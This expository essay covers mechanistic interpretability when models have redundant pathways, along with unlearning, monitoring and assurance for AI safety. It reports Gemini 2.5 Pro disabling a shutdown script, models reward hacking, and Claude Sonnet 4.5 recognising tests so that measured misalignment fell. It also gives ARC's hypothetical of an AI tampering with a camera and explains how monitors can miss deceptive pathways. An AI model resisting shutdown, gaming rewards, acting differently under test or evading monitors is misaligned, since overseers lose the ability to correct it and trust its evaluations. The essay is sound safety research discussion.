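| Output with nothing removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output after each of the four combinations of removals | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| The same four, plus removing A with B held at its normal value | 1/5 | 0 | 3/10 |

A researcher could still protect a favourite explanation by asking only easy questions. Someone who prefers SUM could stop after the first row, where SUM fits perfectly, but OR and BACKUP fit perfectly there too, so the result is no reason to prefer SUM. If at least one candidate fits perfectly on every question, dropping some questions can't eliminate any of the perfect candidates and may add others. A researcher could also get a unique winner by considering very few candidates, so readers need to know what the candidates were.

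Another check is to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the model. Twenty random versions are enough for a significant result at the usual 5% level, because the real model would score higher than all of them by chance only 1 time in 21.

Papers rarely state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found none with a section on these assumptions. A second review of 30 papers, coded by two people, also found none. Lin and Liu want authors to state whether a claim is causal, how the evidence should establish it, and which assumptions this requires. They also want authors to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. They write that "validation is not identification." A high faithfulness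 score shows that an explanation passed a test, but not that rival explanations would have failed it.

### A declaration for the name task

The three connections that Chen, Jin and colleagues found in all of their circuits for the name task make a good example, because the researchers removed every combination of them from the full model. A declaration for an explanation of their role could look like this:

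| What to declare | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Variables | Whether each of three connections in GPT-2 small is intact: from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output |
| Contrast | Why the right name gets a higher probability than the other name, and not a lower one |
| Inputs | Sentences with two names, in both orders |
| Interventions | Setting any combination of the three connections to zero and leaving everything else in place |

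We compare three explanations. The model might need all three connections, as it would if they formed a single chain. It might need only one, as in an OR. Or it might need any two. The table shows whether each explanation predicts that the model will usually choose the right name.

| Connections removed | Measured accuracy | If it needs all three | If it needs any two | If it needs only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
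| None | 100% | Right | Right | Right |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| All three | 31.2% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Only "it needs any two" fits all eight combinations, so the evidence singles out one of the three explanations. But this explanation is only a rule about what happens when we remove connections. It doesn't explain why accuracy falls well below 50%, which means that the rest of the model usually gives the wrong name a higher probability. Also, once we cut head 10.7's connection to the output, the head's input from the first MLP layer can matter only through later components that use the head's output, and the rule doesn't identify those components.

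If we change any line of the declaration, for example by asking why the model chose "Mary" over "the", we need new evidence.

Chen, Jin and colleagues found circuits that avoid all three connections. These don't contradict the rule that the model needs two of the three, because they were found for a single order of names and run with everything else set to zero. Both the inputs and the interventions therefore differ from those in the declaration.

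## Explanations that would serve alignment

Researchers have to decide what an explanation is for before they declare what it covers. In AI alignment, they may want to predict how a model will respond to new inputs, remove a behaviour, detect an internal state such as an intention to deceive, or assure other people that a behaviour can't occur. Redundant pathways affect these aims differently, so an explanation that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

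### Predicting answers to new inputs

Suppose a model has two pathways, A and B, that can each answer a question. If the model gives the shared answer whenever the pathways agree, a researcher who understands only A can mispredict the model only on inputs where they disagree. The researcher's error rate is therefore no higher than the proportion of such inputs. That proportion could be 1% in testing and 30% in use, because pathways that agree on ordinary inputs may disagree on unusual ones. Knowing where the pathways disagree helps more with prediction than knowing every step of either one.

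Readable parts don't automatically help with this. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recall predicting that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

A much cruder explanation worked well in another of the team's studies. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown did, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the model. However, this result applies only to prompts that settle the conflict in this way. If some other goal conflicted with shutdown, a different pathway might determine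 what the model does.

### Removing a behaviour

An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour has to disable every pathway that can produce it. A set of components is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when everything else is removed. With a complete list of the sufficient sets, the engineer can remove at least one component from each. The remaining components can't be a sufficient set, because every sufficient set includes a component that was removed. In OR, the engineer has to remove both A and B. If the list omits a sufficient set, the removal can leave the behaviour intact.

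Finding where a model stores a fact may not show where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of the sentence, then restored the normal values of a few layers at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. They then edited the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a false answer. At layer 6, where the editing method is normally applied, the edits worked slightly worse for facts that the first test had located there (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%.

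The second result is less surprising given that the edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation was therefore between the last layer and the others, which left little for the fact's location to explain. The high scores also show that an engineer can install a false answer at almost any of these layers. The edit only has to outweigh the original pathway, which may still be there. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts without replacing them, and the location was still a poor guide to which layer to edit.

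The same problem arises with broader behaviours. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, started from a known method for making a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. It shifts the outputs of the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separate true answers from false ones. Shifting 16 random heads in the same way did much less, which seemed to show that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as adjusting the whole model. They also tried 24 heads one at a time, and five were each enough alone.

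A successful edit therefore shows that a location can control a behaviour, but not that the behaviour normally comes from there. If small changes in many places can produce a behaviour, later training has many ways to bring it back, which may explain why removal is fragile.

### Knowledge that comes back

Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge, such as how to build a weapon, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Studies from 2026 repeatedly found that the knowledge was still accessible by another route.

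Rewording a prompt is one route to facts that a model seemed to have forgotten. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examines edited models that matched a model retrained without the facts, but only on the phrasings used in the unlearning. On new phrasings, their average error on the "forgotten" facts was 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned them. For a single prediction, this means a probability about 17 times as high. Methods that train the model against specific sentences were especially prone to this, and 77–87% of the models they produced failed the test with new phrasings. Methods that edit the weights more directly generalised better but damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

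A model can also recover a removed fact from other facts. Suppose an engineer removes the fact that Ana was born in Lisbon but leaves in the name of the hospital where she was born and the hospital's location. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats each such chain of facts as a path to the removed one, and counts a path as broken if at least one of its facts is missing from the model. A path needs all of its facts (an AND), but any one unbroken path is enough (an OR), so the engineer has to break every path. Breaking a path also means removing a fact that may have been harmless.

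Later training can restore knowledge too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models recovered forgotten answers after fine-tuning on sentences with the same format about different people or things. Fine-tuning on sentences about the same people or things in a different format didn't have this effect. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied two-layer networks small enough for researchers to read each concept from the weights. Erased concepts returned in these networks even after training on unrelated material.

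Erased knowledge can partly return even when later edits only remove other concepts. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes erasing a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, and then erasing two unrelated concepts. The error on the Eiffel Tower fact rose from 0.05 nats to 8.91 after the first erasure, then fell to 5.21 after the second and 4.85 after the third. For a single prediction, this means the probability of the right answer fell from 95% to about 1 in 7,400, then recovered to about 1 in 130. The recovery was far from complete, but an engineer who checked the model only after the first erasure would have underestimated what it could still produce.

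These results don't prove that the models had several pathways to each fact, because an edit that blocks a single pathway on some inputs would look similar. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models that were supposed to have forgotten hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge. They compare the mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden response that certain inputs trigger. If they are right, the original pathway is still there and unlearning has added another that overrides it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing a model's internal representations, as well as its answers, with those of a model retrained without the data. This test is demanding because it requires retraining a large model, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

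### Detecting a state

A monitor needs only one reliable sign of the state it is meant to detect, not the mechanism behind it. Redundancy can even help. In OR, the input u is visible in both A and B, so a monitor can read either. If a model forms an intention to deceive and can then act on it through any of ten pathways, detecting the intention covers all ten. But if the model can also reach the deceptive answer without forming that intention, the monitor will miss the deception. A monitor is therefore well placed before the pathways separate or after they meet.

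Several signs are better than one if their errors are independent. Suppose 1 in 1,000 answers is deceptive, and a monitor flags 95% of the deceptive answers and 1% of the honest ones. Only about 9% of its alarms will be correct. If we require two such monitors with independent errors to agree, about 90% of alarms will be correct, while the share of deceptive answers caught falls only from 95% to 90%. Requiring agreement would not help if both monitors used the same signal, because they would make the same mistakes.

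The usual tool for detection is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, such as cheating on an evaluation. Goodfire's probes can detect it while the model is running. Shone and Dunlap tried to avoid training by choosing individual neurons as detectors, based on what each neuron does. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches.

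A direction that represents a state can also help researchers correct a misleading test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to find the full circuit the model uses to recognise tests. The correction was only partial, so the rate might differ if the model couldn't recognise the test at all.

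Probes can find only what researchers have thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used these descriptions to find cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. They checked these findings with other methods.

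These checks matter because training doesn't reward descriptions for being true. Two descriptions that lead to the same reconstruction get the same reward, even if only one is accurate. The critical essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given phrase, and that the first model may invent the thoughts that researchers are trying to monitor. This is a serious problem if the text is the only evidence, but less so if researchers use the text to form a hypothesis and then test it separately.

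### Assuring that a behaviour can't occur

To assure people that a behaviour can't occur, we need a claim about every pathway and every relevant input. One sufficient circuit never supports such a claim, however well it scores. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding as one of the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety.

The strictest approach is to prove something about the model directly from its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. Running every input would also prove such a bound, but four numbers between 0 and 63 give 16.8 million inputs, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. An explanation of the mechanism shortens the proof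 because it shows which inputs we can treat together. The researchers compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds.

Small unexplained errors were a major obstacle because they accumulate. Suppose each of the 157 terms in GPT-2 small's final sum can change the logit of a forbidden token by at most 0.1. If we know nothing else about the terms, we have to assume that together they could raise the logit by 15.7. If each term raised or lowered the logit by 0.1 at random, the total change would typically be about 1.25. But we can't assume in a proof that the directions are random without evidence, and the assumption may well be false for redundant pathways, which tend to change the logit in the same direction.

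The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, has looked for arguments that are weaker than proofs but easier to find. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu propose treating quantities as independent until someone points out a connection, and then revising the estimate. The initial estimate can be too low when pathways share a weakness. Suppose two pathways each make a model refuse a dangerous request, and each fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs. If we treat the failures as independent, we estimate that both fail on 1 input in a million. But if the same inputs defeat both, the true figure is 1 in 1,000.

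One intended use of such arguments is mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether an output arose for the usual reason. In ARC's standard example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a camera shows whether the diamond is there. During training, the camera shows a diamond because there is one. Later, the system might tamper with the camera to show a diamond that is gone. The picture is the same in both cases, but the explanation that worked in training doesn't account for the picture after tampering, so the method should flag it. It could do this without a list of the possible kinds of tampering.

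Redundancy makes it harder to say what the usual reason is. In BACKUP, B is inactive on every trusted example, so the method would raise an alarm if B took over, even if B were harmless. In OR, both parts are active on the trusted examples. If the explanation includes both, it will also account for a new output that comes from B alone. A stricter test would check whether A is enough to explain the trusted examples and then flag any output that needs B. This would catch more unusual outputs but raise more false alarms. To automate either test, researchers need a formal definition of an explanation and an efficient way to find one, and both are difficult problems. Even a working detector would catch an abnormal output only as it happened, and couldn't show in advance that none would occur.

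### Choosing a form of explanation

A single circuit is only one way to explain a behaviour. The table compares five alternatives that can take redundancy into account.

| Form of explanation | What we can conclude from it | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of sufficient sets | Which parts can produce the behaviour and, if the list is complete, which removals will stop it | The number of sets to test doubles with each component | It omits a set, or includes one that works only in isolation |
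| Explanation indexed by what has been removed | What produces the output in the intact model and after each removal in the index | A separate explanation for each removal | Someone removes a combination outside the index |
| Shared core with stated variation | Which parts most of the circuits found so far have in common | Many repeated searches | The core is empty, or reflects the habits of the search method |
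| Higher-level algorithm with a stated domain | What the model will answer within the domain, whichever pathway is at work | Tests that the pathways agree throughout the domain | The model receives inputs from outside the domain |
| Statistical account | How often the behaviour occurs, with a margin of error | Many representative samples | The behaviour is very rare, or use differs from testing |

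Only the list of sufficient sets directly matches what removal requires, but nobody can complete it for a large model. An index is more manageable if it covers only small removals. Removing GPT-2 small's attention heads one or two at a time is feasible, but would have missed the surprising result in the name task, which came from removing three together. Researchers can keep the index short by starting from components they already know about, as Conditional Co-Ablation does.

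A shared core is most useful when it is a bottleneck that every pathway passes through, because removing it then stops them all. When the core is empty, as in OR, all the information is in the description of the variation ("either A or B"). A search method that always prefers certain connections could also make the core too large, so researchers should compare results from different methods.

For prediction, a higher-level algorithm is usually the best choice because it doesn't require us to track every pathway. During deployment, an engineer can also treat the model's answers with more caution when an input falls outside the explanation's stated domain.

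*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for the statistical approach, in which an explanation is an estimate from a limited number of observations, with a stated uncertainty. This suits claims like "A contributes more than B on 80% of prompts, give or take 3 points". It is less suited to assurance that a behaviour won't occur. If a behaviour doesn't occur in *n* independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses. The calculation doesn't apply if users' prompts differ from the test prompts, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

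### Training models with fewer pathways

Researchers can also train models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then searched for circuits for simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit worked with the rest of the model removed, and the model failed at the task without the circuit. Neither part of OR would pass the second test alone, because the other part could still produce the output.

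The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and leading language models are thousands of times larger than that. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2025), Florent Draye and colleagues reduced the computation needed by making only the attention connections sparse, after normal training. They removed over 99% of these connections from models of up to a billion parameters with almost no loss in performance. The MLP layers stayed dense, so they could still contain redundancy.

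Sparse weights don't guarantee a single pathway either, because a sparse network can contain two small copies of the same circuit. An earlier study of toy networks found that sparsity was only weakly related to whether the circuit was unique. There may also be a trade-off with robustness, since networks that concentrate their computation in fewer neurons degrade more when they lose some of them.

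To remove one kind of knowledge from a model, it may be enough to control where the model stores it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a method that reserves some of a model's parameters for a domain such as biology. During training, examples labelled as part of the domain update only those parameters, which an engineer can later delete. Unlabelled examples from the domain also mostly updated the reserved parameters, so the labels don't have to be perfect. The method is meant to stop a second pathway from forming, so the engineer doesn't have to find one later.

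However, developers have to plan the removal before training begins. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a method for models that are already trained and consist partly of "experts", separate subnetworks of which only a few process each token. The method moves hazardous knowledge into experts that an engineer can remove. Neither approach prevents a model from inferring a deleted fact from those that remain.

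### What laboratories now prioritise

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team write that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. They now start with a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try simple methods such as prompting and probes first. They gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after finding that simpler methods often worked better when researchers already knew what to look for, though sparse autoencoders were useful for discovering unexpected things in a model. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, opened his talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda doesn't see a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems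 are thinking.

The team also ask for stronger justification from projects on toy models and GPT-2 small, whose quirks may not carry over to the most advanced models. This concern applies to much of the detailed evidence about backup components, which comes from GPT-2 small. Those experiments are worth repeating on newer models, because an engineer who removes a behaviour from one of them needs to know whether that behaviour has backups.

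Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to focus mainly on fully understanding a model's mechanisms, and now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may reveal less about what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Investigations of real incidents also often depend on what a model was representing when it acted. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving more tractable than fully explaining the mechanisms, and that such tools already underlie production monitors, although the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

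These priorities make sense for detection, which doesn't require explaining the complete mechanism, but they are less useful for assurance. A monitor can perform well on every case researchers have examined and still miss a pathway that doesn't produce the sign it checks for.

This is the best reason to keep looking for full mechanisms, but critics of the pragmatic approach have others. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that measurable tasks crowd out understanding, because researchers have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, and only work that beats those methods survives. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader objected that the most important scientific discoveries rarely have a foreseeable use, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have planned for theirs. The team accept that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs,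 and think part of the field should pursue it, but they expect researchers to do too much of it if left to choose for themselves.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from a model's ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders. Researchers may therefore be able to trace mechanisms without first training a sparse autoencoder, whose features can change with the random seed. Sparsity makes each mechanism easier to describe, but a sparse circuit can still leave out a redundant pathway, so finding one doesn't show that researchers have found every mechanism.

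A test of this could combine the two approaches. Google DeepMind's team praise auditing games, in which some researchers give a model a hidden goal and others try to discover it. In a version for redundancy, researchers would give some models two separate pathways to the same behaviour and others only one. They would show the auditors one pathway in each model, then ask them to look for a second and say how confident they were that nothing was left to find.
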